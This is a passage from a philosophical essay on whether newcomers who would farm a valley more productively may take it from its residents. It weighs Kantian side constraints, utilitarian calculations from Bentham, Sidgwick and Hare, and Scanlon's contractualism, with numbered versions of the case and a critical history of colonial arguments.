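Nozick took that principle from the German philosopher Immanuel Kant, who had asked whether settlers may take land for a good end. In the *Doctrine of Right*, the part of his *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that deals with law and property, Kant imagines Europeans who have chosen to settle near a people with whom they have no prospect of forming a common legal order, such as the American Indians, the Khoikhoi of southern Africa (whom he calls Hottentots) or the inhabitants of Australia. He asks whether the Europeans may found colonies by force to bring these people under law, and whether they may buy the land by fraud, "making use of our superiority without regard for their first possession" (quoted in Kleingeld 2014, *Kant's Second Thoughts on Colonialism*).

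Kant then considers an argument much like Vattel's and Monroe's, that without such methods, large regions that are now populous would have stayed empty of civilized people and the purpose of creation would have failed. He doesn't dispute that the regions filled up, but he replies that the argument lets a good end justify any means, and that this way of acquiring land is "to be repudiated".

Near the end of the book, he returns to the subject and argues that people may settle without asking if they stay far enough away not to encroach on anyone's use of land. But herders and hunters depend on large open regions, so settlers who want land there need a contract, and one that doesn't exploit the residents' ignorance about what they are giving up. Vattel had concluded from the same dependence on large regions that settlers didn't need the residents' agreement.

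Kant also considers the objection that if everybody had been this scrupulous about using force to found a legal order, the whole earth might still be lawless, and nobody's rights would be secure. This is an argument for minimizing violations, since it defends one injustice as the way to prevent many later ones. Kant answers that revolutionaries use the same excuse for being unjust once to make justice safer afterwards. Readers who think some revolutions were justified may find this comparison less damaging to the objection than he intended.

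He did think that people living side by side may force one another to enter a common legal order, because property is insecure without one. But he specified that neither nature nor chance had brought the settlers to their new neighbours, which may be why he didn't extend this permission to them. The newcomers in the valley case are in the same position, since they already have somewhere tolerable to live.

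Kant has little sympathy for the labour argument either. He regarded cultivation as only one sign that somebody has taken possession of land, and thought other signs would work as well with less effort. On his view, a person who works a field that already belongs to someone else loses that work to the owner. Williams (2014), in *Colonialism in Kant's Political Philosophy*, contrasts this view with Locke's and stresses that Kant lets people visit any part of the earth to seek contact and trade but gives them no automatic right to settle. According to Kleingeld, the hosts may turn visitors away unless this would lead to the visitors' deaths. On this account, newcomers have a right to come and make an offer, which the residents may decline.

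### Kant's earlier view

Kant had not always thought this. Kleingeld shows that Kant defended European colonialism through the 1780s and into the early 1790s. In lectures that he probably gave in 1782, he said that India would be happier under a European sovereign. In lectures from 1792, he described the Caribbean sugar islands by the number of enslaved people on each, and called that number the proper standard of wealth. Three years later, in *Toward Perpetual Peace*, he condemned slavery on the same islands as the cruellest of all, and was glad that the islands yielded no true profit.

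His basic moral principle had not changed in between. He had already forbidden using human beings merely as means in the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). But during the same decade, he ranked the races, held that people who were not white could not govern themselves, and used this ranking to justify colonial rule. According to Kleingeld, he gave up the ranking in the mid-1790s while working out his political philosophy, and from then on he held that Europeans had to obtain the consent of Africans, Asians and Native Americans.

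Nobody knows exactly why he changed his mind, and Kleingeld has found no passage where he admits he was wrong. She suggests possible influences, including the French Revolution, the uprising of enslaved people in what is now Haiti, and criticism from Georg Forster, who had sailed with Captain Cook. The philosopher Robert Bernasconi doubts that Kant ever gave up his racism, and points out that Kant republished his essays on race in the late 1790s. Kleingeld replies that the ranking was never the main subject of those essays, and that Kant left it out of the published version of his anthropology lectures in 1798, though he had taught it in that course for years.

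The remark that Indians would be happier under someone else's control is the most useful part of this history for the valley case, because it resembles the newcomers' offer to double the residents' well-being. The later Kant could have granted that prediction and still required India's consent. But someone can accept side constraints and still exempt whole peoples from their protection. For years Kant held a principle that should have led him to require consent, and he didn't apply it to peoples he thought unfit to decide for themselves.

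### The right to use land less productively

The side constraint clearly forbids what the newcomers do in Version A, because they force a loss of 6 on each resident for the sake of other people.

In version D, the residents have heard every offer and said no. The newcomers must then leave them alone, and everyone stays at 10. Each newcomer goes without 40 points of well-being that the valley could have provided. A defender of side constraints should admit that this is a real loss, and may even think the residents selfish or foolish to refuse, while still holding that they have a right to refuse.

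Good judgment lets the newcomers predict what would happen if they farmed the valley, and impartiality keeps them from exaggerating it, but neither gives them the authority to decide what happens there. A surgeon may know exactly how much an operation would help and have no interest in the fee, but the patient can still refuse the operation. If she had the right to decide only when she agreed with the best available judgment, her right would give her no say, because the surgeon could always act on that judgment without her.

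Kant applied the same idea to land. He held that a hunting people may certainly resist herders or farmers who want to change how it uses its land, and that farmers may likewise resist people who want to plant orchards. Both may do so as long as they keep within their own boundaries, because how they live there is up to them. Vattel would have ranked most of these ways of life by productivity, but Kant's answer did not depend on the ranking. The right would not allow the residents to harm people outside the valley by poisoning a river those people drink from, but leaving the newcomers at 10 does not harm them in this way.

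The separateness of persons supports this conclusion only indirectly. If the newcomers take the valley against the residents' refusal and then pay them as in version C, each resident ends up at 20. Nobody has sacrificed the residents' well-being for the sake of others, so an argument against sacrifice doesn't apply. Nozick acknowledged a gap of this kind when he said that further steps would be needed to rule out using force on people for their own benefit, and that these steps would have to start from the fact that each person has his own life *to lead*. On that reading, the newcomers wrong the residents by making a decision that belonged to the residents, even if the decision is a good one. Whether payment can ever make up for this is a separate question.

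### Rights in land and rights in one's body

One objection to the comparison with surgery is that a patient's right over her body takes nothing away from anyone else, but the residents claim a valley without asking outsiders, who then lose the freedom to walk, hunt and plant there. Perhaps people have strong rights over their bodies and much weaker ones over land.

The constraint Nozick defends is mainly a constraint on aggression, and who counts as the aggressor may depend on who owns the land. Suppose the residents of a valley all spend a month at the coast, and the newcomers move in without touching anybody. When the residents return, they will be the ones who need force to get the valley back. Whether they are defending themselves or attacking peaceful farmers depends on who owns the valley. The separateness of persons doesn't settle who owns it, since a valley is not part of a person.

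Kant recognized this difficulty. He held that one person's will can't by itself oblige everyone else, and that only the united will of all can. Property is therefore provisional until people live under a common legal order. Kant thought that others must respect even provisional possession in the meantime, so a much better use wouldn't be enough to override it. The newcomers' will is as one-sided as the residents' was, so they can't bind the residents by taking the valley any more than the residents could bind them by claiming it, and the residents were there first.

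Another reply appeals to Stilz's right of occupancy, which she bases on people's *located life plans*, a term she uses in an interview published by the Carnegie Council. If she is right, eviction does far more than take away an external possession, because it breaks up the only lives people have. That brings the case closer to those where Nozick's argument is strongest. Heyward (2020) proposes extending the theory to include a right against "nonspatial removal", based on the same interest in located life plans. This could matter if the newcomers let the residents keep their houses but transformed the valley around them.

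The valley figures already include these losses, but they measure only how bad it is for a resident to leave. Stilz's right concerns who may make her leave. This distinction answers a defender of the better-use principle who could object that occupancy seems to count the losses twice.

Occupancy has limits as a reply. It protects people with settled routines more easily than people who move unpredictably, and it gives little protection to land on which nobody's plans depend. If half the valley were such land and the newcomers wanted only that half, farming it might not violate anyone's right of occupancy. In version D, residents who refuse simply because the valley is theirs may also be claiming more than occupancy gives them.

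Ferguson and Veneziani (2020), in *Territorial rights and colonial wrongs*, defend something closer to ownership. They argue that colonialism was wrong partly because it violated territorial rights that indigenous peoples had acquired. In their view, early writers such as Locke asked too much of the act of acquiring land, which had to link a person to a piece of land, limit how much he could hold and justify his holding it. Modern theories can leave the limits to a proviso and the justification to other moral arguments, so acquisition only has to show which land belongs to whom. On the simplest version, a group must make clear to others that it claims a definite area. Farming does this, but so do flags, notices and barriers, and indigenous peoples made their claims clear by resisting the colonizers.

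If the residents took no more than a proviso allows, they left the newcomers everything the newcomers were entitled to, which answers the complaint that nobody asked them. Ferguson and Veneziani test this with the strictest proviso they consider, which allows each person only an equal share of the world's resources, and argue that colonizers already controlled more resources than the people they colonized did. The valley case doesn't say how much land the newcomers have at home. If they have much less than an equal share, they may have a complaint about distribution, but that complaint wouldn't depend on how well they farm.

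The newcomers probably couldn't create a claim by making themselves needy. Ferguson and Veneziani imagine Bob, who is well off, leaving his house with nothing and sitting on Alice's front step until he is hungry. It would be kind of Alice to feed him, but she doesn't owe him part of her house. The neighbours in Waldron's drought have a better case than Bob because they have no supply of their own to return to. The newcomers have homes, so if they camped at the edge of the valley until their food ran out, they would be more like Bob than like the neighbours.

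The residents may also have a bad title, perhaps because their grandparents drove out somebody else, as has happened in many places. Ferguson and Veneziani answer that a third party who takes stolen land still takes what belongs to the original owners. The residents' bad title would therefore give those owners or their heirs, not the newcomers, a claim to the valley.

### How much good would be enough?

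Suppose a plant that grows only in the valley could stop an epidemic that will otherwise kill a million people, and the residents won't let anyone in to pick it. Few people would think it wrong to go in anyway. If it isn't wrong, side constraints on entering land are not absolute. On threshold views, it is permissible to break a constraint when enough is at stake. The newcomers can then ask whether a gain of 4,000 against a loss of 600 is enough.

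In a footnote, Nozick says that he hopes largely to avoid the question of whether side constraints are absolute or whether people may violate them to prevent "catastrophic moral horror". But his discussion of tools suggests that he would have found thresholds awkward. Imagine that someone lends you a tool on condition that you don't use it in a certain way unless the gain exceeds a stated amount. You can't use it entirely as you like, but it is still a tool, even with regard to that condition. A person whose rights may be overridden when the gain is large enough seems to be in a similar position. Someone who holds a threshold view can reply that allowing others to sacrifice a person only to prevent a catastrophe is very different from allowing them to do so for any net gain.

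How great the difference is depends on where the threshold lies. The simplest threshold is a ratio *k*, so that people may violate a right when

gain ≥ *k* × loss.

If *k* is 1, there is no constraint, and people may do whatever doesn't lower the total. If *k* is infinite, the constraint is absolute. The gain in the valley is about 6.7 times the loss, so the newcomers may take the land if *k* is 6 but not if it is 7.

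A ratio as low as 6 is hard to defend. Applied to killing, it would let a surgeon kill one patient to save seven others, if all their lives were worth about the same to them, which side constraints are supposed to rule out. Rights in land may be weaker than rights over one's body, so *k* could be lower for land. But if a guitar's owner plays it once a month and a gifted neighbour would get seven times as much from it, a ratio of 6 would let the neighbour take it. Others could take almost anything we own if they would enjoy it enough, which is close to Madison's complaint about the better-use principle.

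Governments take land for public projects when the gains are much smaller than this, but they usually have to pay for it. The newcomers are not the residents' government, and in version A they pay nothing, so ordinary practice may not support accepting a low ratio in their case.

The total gain works no better as a threshold. Suppose a total gain of a million points is enough. Then a million outsiders who would each gain one point could evict the residents, though each would miss out on little by staying at home. This is especially odd for someone who bases side constraints on the separateness of persons, since no single person receives the million points.

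The epidemic example is more convincing because the people outside the valley will die without the plant. A threshold that requires a disaster of this kind fits that example and still lets the owner keep the guitar. The newcomers' situation doesn't meet it. If they stay out, they remain at 10, as well off as the residents were before anyone arrived, and nobody considered the residents' lives a catastrophe.

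Version A would probably fail even with a lower threshold, because rights may be overridden only as far as necessary, and the newcomers don't need to impose the loss. They could pay the residents 600 and still keep 3,400 of the gain.

In version D the newcomers can't get the land without overriding the residents. But if they then pay as in version C, the residents lose no well-being, so a test based on the ratio of gain to loss permits the taking, however high we set *k*. Such a test would always let people force a bargain on others as long as they paid enough. It goes wrong because it measures only lost well-being, while the residents lose the decision about their land. To set a threshold for version D, we would need to know how much good justifies overriding someone's decision about what is theirs, and we can't learn that by comparing 4,000 with 600.

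## Consequentialism

Consequentialists think we can learn most of what we need to know by comparing 4,000 with 600. On their view, the residents' title to the valley, refusal to sell and earlier arrival matter only if they affect how well people's lives go. If the figures already include those effects, consequentialists have nothing else to weigh against a gain of 3,400.

### The direct calculation

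*Act consequentialism* judges each act by its own results. In utilitarianism, its most familiar form, the results that count are gains and losses in well-being, and a point counts the same whether a resident or a newcomer gets it. The two groups have 2,000 points between them if the newcomers stay out and 5,400 if they take the valley as in version A. Taking it is therefore permissible. On the maximizing view, which requires people to do whatever produces the most good, it is also a duty, and newcomers who stayed home out of respect for the residents would be acting wrongly. A more relaxed version requires only a good enough result, and might leave the newcomers free to stay away.

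The same reasoning applies to the residents. They could bring about the gain themselves by leaving, so on the maximizing view they ought to hand over the valley voluntarily. A defender of side constraints upholds their refusal in version D, but a maximizing consequentialist has to say it is wrong. That is a lot to ask of the residents, since without compensation each would give up six points out of ten for people who are no worse off than they are.

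Since versions A, B and C have the same total, compensation matters in itself only if distribution does. Consequentialists can say that it does. *Non-consequentialist utilitarianism* points out that they may treat well-being as only one part of the good, alongside others such as equality, beauty and the fulfilment of rights. Before anyone moves, all 200 people are at 10. The gap between the groups is then 46 points in version A, 34 in B and 14 in C. If the newcomers handed over 2,300, everyone would be at 27.

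Anyone who cares about equality will therefore rank C above B and B above A, but they need not think A worse than leaving the residents alone. Suppose we give extra weight to people who have less by treating every doubling of well-being as equally valuable, whatever the starting level. In A, the residents' well-being falls by a factor of 2.5 and the newcomers' rises by a factor of 5, so A still counts as an improvement. To reject A because of its distribution, we would need to favour the worse-off more heavily than that.

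### Output and well-being

The better-use principle is about productivity, but utilitarians care about a larger harvest only if it improves somebody's life. Suppose the newcomers would gain only 5 points each from the valley. The sum is 500 − 600 = −100, so taking the land does more harm than good, however large the harvest.

This could easily happen, because extra wealth usually does less for people the more they already have. In *Principles of the Civil Code*, Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, imagined owning £1,000 and betting £500 of it at even odds. Losing would take half his fortune, but he counts winning as a gain of only a third, since £500 is a third of the £1,500 he would then have. The bet is therefore fair in money but unfavourable in happiness. His *Pannomial Fragments* applies the same idea to transfers between two equally rich people, where the loser loses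 more happiness than the gainer gains. The residents and the newcomers start out equal, so the presumption is against moving the land, and the newcomers can overcome it only by producing a good deal more.

How much more depends on how quickly the benefits tail off. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of what a newcomer has to live on adds 1.5 points. Ten times as much, Locke's cautious ratio, is a little over three doublings and adds about 5 points, so the taking does net harm. A hundred times as much adds about 10 points, and the taking produces a net gain of 400. To gain the 40 points assumed in the valley case, the newcomers would need about a hundred million times as much. If anything like this is true of real people, the newcomers must be getting something from the valley besides more food, and the case assumes a very generous benefit for them.

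Diminishing returns also give utilitarians a reason to favour compensation. This reason doesn't show in the valley figures because they assume that people can transfer well-being directly. If people transferred real goods instead, a sack of grain would do more for a resident at 4 than for a newcomer at 50. Total well-being would then rise as the newcomers shared their harvest, so a utilitarian would prefer B to A even without caring about equality.

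It is easy to undercount what residents lose when they lose their land. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, noted that the market price of land may not make up for its loss. For example, a shopkeeper who has to move also loses his customers. In *The Elements of Politics* (1891), Sidgwick thought that owners should also be compensated for their attachment to a place, but that their claims would have no limit if each owner could name his own figure. He proposed basing the payment on the attachment an average owner would feel in the same position. This is practical, but residents with unusually strong ties to their valley would get less than they had lost.

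It may also matter which theory of well-being is right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism*, hedonists hold that only felt satisfaction and frustration affect how well off someone is, while the desire-fulfilment theory holds that getting what you want benefits you even if you never find out. If the residents want the valley to stay with their descendants, then on the desire-fulfilment theory they lose something when it doesn't, however pleasant their new homes are. This theory also makes Version D hard to describe. In Version D, the residents refuse for some reason other than their own good, but if they strongly wish to keep the valley, fulfilling that wish would itself be good for them.

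### Security

So far the calculation has covered only the 200 people in the valley case. Bentham divided the harm of attacks on property into four parts. Two fall on the owners, who go without what was taken and suffer the pain of losing something they had built their plans around, perhaps an inheritance or the product of years of work. The 600 includes these harms. The other two fall on other owners, who hear what happened and start to fear for their own property. If it happens often enough, they stop working for a future they don't expect to enjoy.

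These wider effects can reverse the result. If 3,500 people in other valleys learn of the eviction and each lose one point to worry, the gain of 3,400 becomes a loss of 100.

Bentham thought fear did so much damage because people live largely by looking ahead. He held that expectation joins the separate moments of a life into a plan, and that upsetting it causes a distinct harm, the "pain of disappointed expectation". He therefore made security the main aim of the law. He also distrusted appeals to the public interest. When a government abolishes an official's post without compensation, he argued, one person feels the whole loss, while the saving is spread so thinly that nobody notices it. He insisted on full compensation in any such reform.

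Bentham's argument relies on gains too small to feel, so it doesn't defend the residents in the dispersed version of the valley case, where 4,000 newcomers each feel a gain of 1 point and 100 residents each lose 6. He also argued that anyone who sacrifices one person's fortune to enrich others will always have the same reason to sacrifice another person's. A utilitarian shouldn't accept this, because the reason no longer applies once the next loss is larger than the next gain.

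His views on colonies were mixed. He condemned the Romans for founding colonies on land they had taken from its lawful owners, and thought the practice later harmed Rome itself by leading to constant demands for new divisions of land and eventually to mass confiscations at home. But he also held that only law creates property, and he described the hunting peoples of North America as hordes who were always starving or fighting and had no security to lose. He credited security with producing the farms, roads and busy ports of the Atlantic coast. Residents who hold a valley under their own rules have expectations as firm as any English farmer's, so his principle should protect them, whether or not he would have recognized this. Still, the settlers he admired were William Penn's, and he praised them for using no force.

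### Choosing a rule

If takings do much of their harm by making other people insecure, it may be better to judge rules than single acts. In *Rule Utilitarianism, Equality, and Justice* (1985), the economist John Harsanyi defined act utilitarianism as the theory that the right action is the one with the highest expected social utility, and rule utilitarianism as the theory that the right action is the one that follows the correct moral rule. For a *rule consequentialist*, the correct rules are roughly those that would have the best results if people generally accepted them, so an act can be wrong even when it would do good in the particular case.

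David Hume gave an example that closely resembles the valley in an appendix to his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). The young Cyrus, the future Persian king, had to judge between a tall boy with a short coat and a small boy with a long one, and he gave the long coat to the tall boy. Cyrus was right about the fit, as the newcomers are right about the harvest, but his tutor corrected him because he had considered only the fit and had forgotten the general, inflexible rules that keep peace in society.

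A rule that lets better users take land faces several familiar objections. The assumptions about the newcomer remove some of them, but only for that newcomer.

| Reason against the rule | The newcomer in the valley case | Other people who would use the rule |
|---|---|---|
| They judge in their own favour | Removed, since the newcomer is unbiased | Remains |
| They make honest mistakes about gains and losses | Removed, since the figures are correct | Remains |
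| They lie about their plans to get land | Removed | Remains |
| Other landholders become afraid | Remains | Remains |
| Landholders invest less | Remains | Remains |
| Residents fight back | Remains, unless the figures include the cost | Remains |

The last three reasons survive because they depend on what other people do when they learn they may lose their land, and even a perfectly fair newcomer can frighten them. A fair and accurate judge may worry a poor farmer more than a biased judge would, since the farmer can't hope for a mistake.

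The best rule may still allow some takings. If takers had to leave residents as well off as before, landholders would have less to fear and could invest with more confidence. For newcomers as reliable as those in the valley case, a rule of compulsory purchase at full compensation might well do better than a ban or a rule that allowed version A. It would avoid the bargaining failures that keep land from a better user even when both sides could gain, but it would also let the newcomers override the refusal in version D.

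Prior occupation may be an efficient rule for allocating land. Newman (2007), in *Prior Occupation and Schismatic Principles*, considers this while asking why Canadian courts base Aboriginal title on who occupied the land before the Crown claimed sovereignty. He discusses *Pierson v. Post*, an 1805 New York case in which Post was hunting a fox across unowned land when Pierson took the fox. On one reading, the majority wanted a clear rule for the sake of certainty, while the dissenting judge wanted to reward useful labour. A rule that land belongs to whoever occupied it first can do both. It encourages people to bring unowned land into use, and it is easy to apply, because a court can determine who was there without predicting how much each claimant would produce. Someone who would use the land better can still buy it.

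The argument protects the residents, but only up to a point. Newman points out that if efficiency is why first occupation counts, inefficient use can be a reason to restrict the title once the waste outweighs the value of a clear rule and the harm of dispossession. He finds the limits this could place on Aboriginal title unacceptable, and worries that this reasoning could revive the old colonial arguments. He would base title on a community's connections to its land instead.

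### Hare's archangel

One objection to rule consequentialism is that if a rule exists to do good, it makes little sense to follow it when breaking it would do more good. The philosopher R. M. Hare offered an answer that kept both rules and direct calculation by distinguishing two levels of moral thinking in *Moral Conflicts* (1978). At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles, learned so well that breaking them feels wrong. At the critical level, they work out what would be best for everyone affected, and use this to choose the principles and settle conflicts between them.

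People need the intuitive level because they are often short of time and can easily "cook" the calculation in their own interest. Hare imagined an archangel with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, who would never need the intuitive level because it could inspect every consequence at once and choose the best act overall. Ordinary people do better to train themselves in principles that usually lead to the acts an archangel would choose.

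The newcomer in the valley case is a kind of archangel, so Hare's theory seems to let it calculate directly and take the land. Hare would not be troubled that some readers find this repugnant, because he thought that good principles suit common cases, and so we should expect well-brought-up people to recoil at an uncommon case invented by a philosopher. But an archangel living among ordinary people would also have to consider how they would respond. They can't tell an archangel from a colonizer who thinks he is one, and some of them may copy what it does.

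Hare also warned against rejecting a principle because of rare exceptions. If seat belts reduce injuries in 95 per cent of severe collisions and increase them in 5 per cent, it is rational to wear one. He said that to judge a principle, we have to consider both how much good or harm it does in each kind of case and how often such cases occur.

Suppose that in the valley a justified taking brings the newcomers the usual gain of 4,000 and the residents the usual loss of 600, while in a mistaken one the residents still lose 600 and the newcomers gain nothing. A rule permitting takings then breaks even if only 15 per cent of takers are right, because 15 per cent of 4,000 is 600. So when the possible gains are this large, error alone is a weaker reason for a ban than it first appears. If each taking also causes a loss of 2,000 through fear and conflict, 65 per cent of takers need to be right for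 the rule to break even. It would be rash to expect that, given how badly the colonial claims about farming have held up.

### Sidgwick on thinly peopled land

Sidgwick applied utilitarian reasoning to actual colonies. In discussing how settlers should treat the people already there, he aimed at the "aggregate happiness of all the human beings concerned", and he expressly counted both groups. He accepted that nobody should lose definite property without full compensation and that owners should give it up voluntarily as far as possible. But he denied that hunting peoples, whom he called savages, had an absolute right to keep farmers off their hunting grounds, any more than an English farmer has a right to stop a railway from crossing his fields.

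This followed from Sidgwick's view that people may keep others off land mainly because they can't otherwise make full productive use of it. A community with a great deal of good land lying waste therefore has no unlimited right to exclude orderly settlers who can support themselves, though it may choose among them. Sidgwick applied this to modern states as well as to hunters, which made him more consistent than Vattel.

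On his principles, version A would be wrong. He thought that taking one person's land without compensation because the state happens to want it would damage general security by far more than the community saved. Version B comes closest to his rule for English landowners, which was to pay them what their land was worth apart from the special need for it, so that they neither gained nor lost. He wanted hunting peoples to be compensated for lost hunting and fishing, even where they had claimed no definite property, and to receive whatever share they could of the "advantages of civilisation", which might put them somewhat above 10.

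Sidgwick also considered an owner like the residents in version D. In the Bible, Naboth refuses to sell his vineyard to King Ahab. Sidgwick held that, if the general welfare is our ultimate end, an urgent public need should override such a refusal. The newcomers have no urgent need, but it is hard to see why a utilitarian should require one when the gain in general welfare is large enough without it.

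Sidgwick's main reason for avoiding force, even where he thought it justified in the abstract, was that it would probably cause violent resentment. Oddly, this reason gives more protection to a people that would fight than to one that would leave quietly. In *The Political Philosophy of Henry Sidgwick*, the political philosopher David Miller finds a similar problem in Sidgwick's account of government. He asks why, if a state may hold territory because it governs effectively, the territory should not pass to any state that would govern it better. One answer is that the inhabitants might resist the better government, but then their loyalty to their own state matters only because it makes them harder to rule.

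Miller also notes that Sidgwick counted the colonizers' pride in spreading their civilization as a benefit of colonial rule. If every satisfaction counts, it is hard to exclude this one, so a nation that enjoys ruling others has a stronger case for doing so. Miller asks whether people couldn't learn to take pride in something else. A utilitarian can agree that this would be better, but the pride still counts until they do.

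### Protection that depends on arithmetic

In all these versions of the theory, the residents keep their valley only as long as protecting them has the best consequences overall. Many people think this is the wrong kind of protection, even when it does let the residents stay. The theory also sets no limit on how much one being could be given. Nozick argued this with his utility monster, an imagined being that benefits so much more from everything than others do that the total benefit is highest when it has everything.

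Hare accepted that even his conclusions about slavery depended on facts. *Slaves and Citizens* (1985) describes an imaginary land, Juba, where a benevolent elite runs slave plantations for everyone's good, nobody suffers cruel punishments, and free but poor people from the next island regularly ask to become slaves. Hare argued that in these circumstances it would be right not to abolish slavery, but added that real masters would be very unlikely to behave so well. In a passage quoted in the online discussion *Slavery and Utilitarianism*, he said that a utilitarian can't show by reasoning alone that slavery would be wrong whatever the facts were, and has to study what it did to people. A consequentialist would say the same about dispossession. They can use the historical record to condemn the colonizers, but they can't condemn the newcomers in the same way, because the valley case removes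 the facts that would count against them.

MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell (2023), in *The Rights Objection*, give several replies to this kind of worry. They point out that in real life, someone who thinks a normally disastrous act will turn out well should remember that most people who think so are mistaken. If a thought experiment stipulates that the act will turn out well, a utilitarian may have to accept the unwelcome conclusion. But they argue that rival views fare no better, since absolute constraints can require letting any number of people die and any particular threshold looks arbitrary. A threshold also makes a person's protection depend on how much is at stake for others.

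MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell also suspect that objections of this kind favour whatever arrangement already exists. Each newcomer who stays out misses 40 points, and it can seem arbitrary to care less about this than about a resident's loss of 6 just because the residents arrived earlier. To correct for this bias, they imagine asking people to choose without knowing who they will be. In the valley, someone choosing this way could have 10 points for certain, or an even chance of 4 or 50, which averages 27. Most people would probably take the chance. But the residents already know which group they are in, and in version A none of them ever had a chance of getting the 50.

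## Contractualism

The residents can complain that nobody offered them that choice. Contractualists think the newcomers owe each resident a justification that he could accept while knowing which group he is in. It isn't enough to tell him that the total has gone up by 3,400, since none of the gain goes to him.

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave this view its best-known form in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* quotes the book's definition, on which an act is wrong if it would go against any set of general principles that "no one could reasonably reject" as a basis for informed and unforced agreement. The parties to this imagined agreement want principles that the others could accept too, so threats have no place in it, and having an army does not strengthen the newcomers' objections.

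### Comparing objections

To apply the test to the valley, we compare two principles. One lets people take land without its holders' consent whenever they would gain more from it than the holders would lose. The other forbids this. We then ask what objections someone in each position could raise to each principle. Scanlon admits only *personal* reasons, which people have because of how a principle would affect their own lives. A newcomer therefore can't object that the ban lowers the total benefit, because a lower total isn't itself an effect on anyone's life. A resident can't object that the permission allows wrongful takings, because we are using the test to find out whether they are wrongful.

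Finally, we compare the objections one person at a time. If a resident's objection to the permission is stronger than any single newcomer's objection to the ban, she can reasonably reject the permission, and taking the land is wrong. In his book, Scanlon did not let several weaker objections together outweigh a stronger one. The table shows this comparison for version A, the dispersed version, and a new version with only one newcomer.

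| Version | Each resident, if takings are allowed | Each newcomer, if takings are forbidden | Change in the total from taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 100 newcomers | loses 6, ends at 4 | misses 40, stays at 10 | +3,400 |
| Dispersed: 4,000 newcomers | loses 6, ends at 4 | misses 1, stays at 10 | +3,400 |
| A single newcomer | loses 6, ends at 4 | misses 40, stays at 10 | −560 |

In the dispersed version, a resident would lose six times as much as any newcomer would forgo if the land were not taken, so on a contractualist view the taking is wrong. It would still be wrong if a million newcomers each stood to gain a point. A utilitarian sees no difference between this version and version A, since the total rises by the same amount in both.

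In version A, however, the ban would deny each newcomer nearly seven times what each resident would lose without it. If only the size of the gain or loss matters, the newcomers have the stronger objection and can reasonably reject the ban. Contractualism's refusal to add up gains and losses across people doesn't help the residents here. With a single newcomer it makes their position worse, because one person who would gain 40 could displace 100 people from the valley even though the total would fall, whereas a utilitarian would side with the residents.

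### Scanlon's change of mind about numbers

Scanlon no longer defends the strict form of this comparison. Suppose a lifeguard can reach only one of two rocks before the tide covers them, with five swimmers on one and one on the other. Each swimmer has the same objection to being left to drown. Comparing these objections one at a time gives a tie, so perhaps the lifeguard should toss a coin, but most people think she should save the five. Scanlon had tried to explain this by letting the additional swimmers break the tie, but the philosopher Michael Otsuka pointed out that no swimmer had a strong enough reason of his own to reject a principle that let the lifeguard save the one.

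In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) concludes that the mistake was to compare a person's objection with only the strongest single objection on the other side. Someone deciding whether to reject a principle should consider everyone the rejection would affect. Their reasons then add up for her in the ordinary way, as a father's reasons for leaving work early do when his wife wants help and his daughter wants him to hear her practise. If the lone swimmer rejects a principle of saving the five, one of their reasons balances hers, and the other four still count against rejecting it.

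This revision handles the single newcomer better. A resident who rejects the permission deprives him of 40 points but also spares 99 other residents a loss of 6 points each, so her objection no longer looks unreasonable. The dispersed version becomes harder, because there are 40 newcomers for every resident and each would gain a point. If their reasons add up, a resident may no longer have a sufficient objection.

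Scanlon answers that reasons add up only when they are relevant to the decision. In his best-known example, a technician in a television transmitter room is in great pain, and the company can free him only by interrupting a match with a huge audience. Scanlon thinks the company should interrupt it however many people are watching, because we don't have to count their enjoyment against pain like that. He has no general theory of relevance, and accepts that what counts as relevant is broadly a moral question.

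A newcomer's point is worth more than part of a football match, since it amounts to a tenth of everything that makes her life go well. But nobody has promised the newcomers anything, whereas the company had led its viewers to expect the match. The residents probably still have the better case in the dispersed version, but their case now depends on a judgment about which gains count, which the 1998 theory did not need.

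### What could protect the residents

Derek Parfit, one of Scanlon's main critics, discussed a case in which Grey could give White an organ, which would add many years to White's life and take a few from Grey's. Most people think Grey may keep the organ. But Scanlon had written that you can't reasonably reject a principle because it burdens you if every alternative would burden someone else much more. Parfit called this the Greater Burden Claim and took it to mean that Grey must give up the organ. By the same reasoning, the residents in version A would have to give up the valley.

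The residents might answer that they would end up much worse off than the newcomers. Parfit (2003), in *Justifiability to each person*, argued that comparing people one at a time goes wrong when they start from unequal levels. In one of his later examples, Blue faces 100 days of pain and some other people face 10 days each, and we can relieve either Blue or the others. Most of us would help Blue. Now suppose that everybody faces 100 days, and we can either spare Blue all of hers or spare everyone, including Blue, 10 days. Comparing people one at a time still favours Blue, but Parfit thought it was clearly wrong to help only her. He concluded that Blue has the stronger claim in the first case because she would otherwise be so much worse off than the others. Scanlon is inclined to agree that the strength of a reason can depend on how badly off a person would be without help.

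In version A, the residents would fall to 4, while newcomers who stayed away would remain at 10. Whether this is enough depends on how much extra weight we give to people at low levels. If every doubling counts equally, the newcomers still win, as they did on the consequentialist view. But if the importance of a point falls with the square of a person's level, a point at 4 counts about six times as much as a point at 10. The drop from 10 to 4 then counts as 1/4 − 1/10 = 0.15, and the rise from 10 to 50 as 1/10 − 1/50 = 0.08, so a resident's objection is nearly twice as strong as a newcomer's. We can't determine from Scanlon's formula which weighting is right. Once the newcomers pay enough compensation, no resident ends up below 10, and this kind of objection disappears.

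Residents also have reason to want a say in what happens to their homes, apart from how well they live afterwards. Scanlon has defended the importance of choice since his lectures on *The Significance of Choice*. In *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, he points out that people often have good reason to want their choices to affect how things turn out for them.

An example about hazardous waste suggests that this reason can outweigh a difference in well-being. A city has to move dangerous waste. If it warns the public, more people will get hurt than if it works in secret, because some will ignore the warning and a few will come to look. But if it works in secret, the people who get hurt will have had no chance to protect themselves. Rahul Kumar, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, thinks the city must give the warning, because people have strong reason not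 to let officials hide important information on the grounds that the public can't handle it.

Critics reply that a person who can't resist looking at hazardous waste would be safer if the city kept quiet, so the chance to choose is bad for her. Contractualists answer that we should consider the reasons people generally have in a given position, not one person's peculiarities. This helps the residents in version D, who may look just as perverse when they turn down an offer that would double their well-being. Even if their refusal is unwise, their objection depends on whether people in general have reason to want not to be moved out of their homes without their agreement, and most people plainly do. It's less clear how strong this reason is when someone else would miss out on 40 points.

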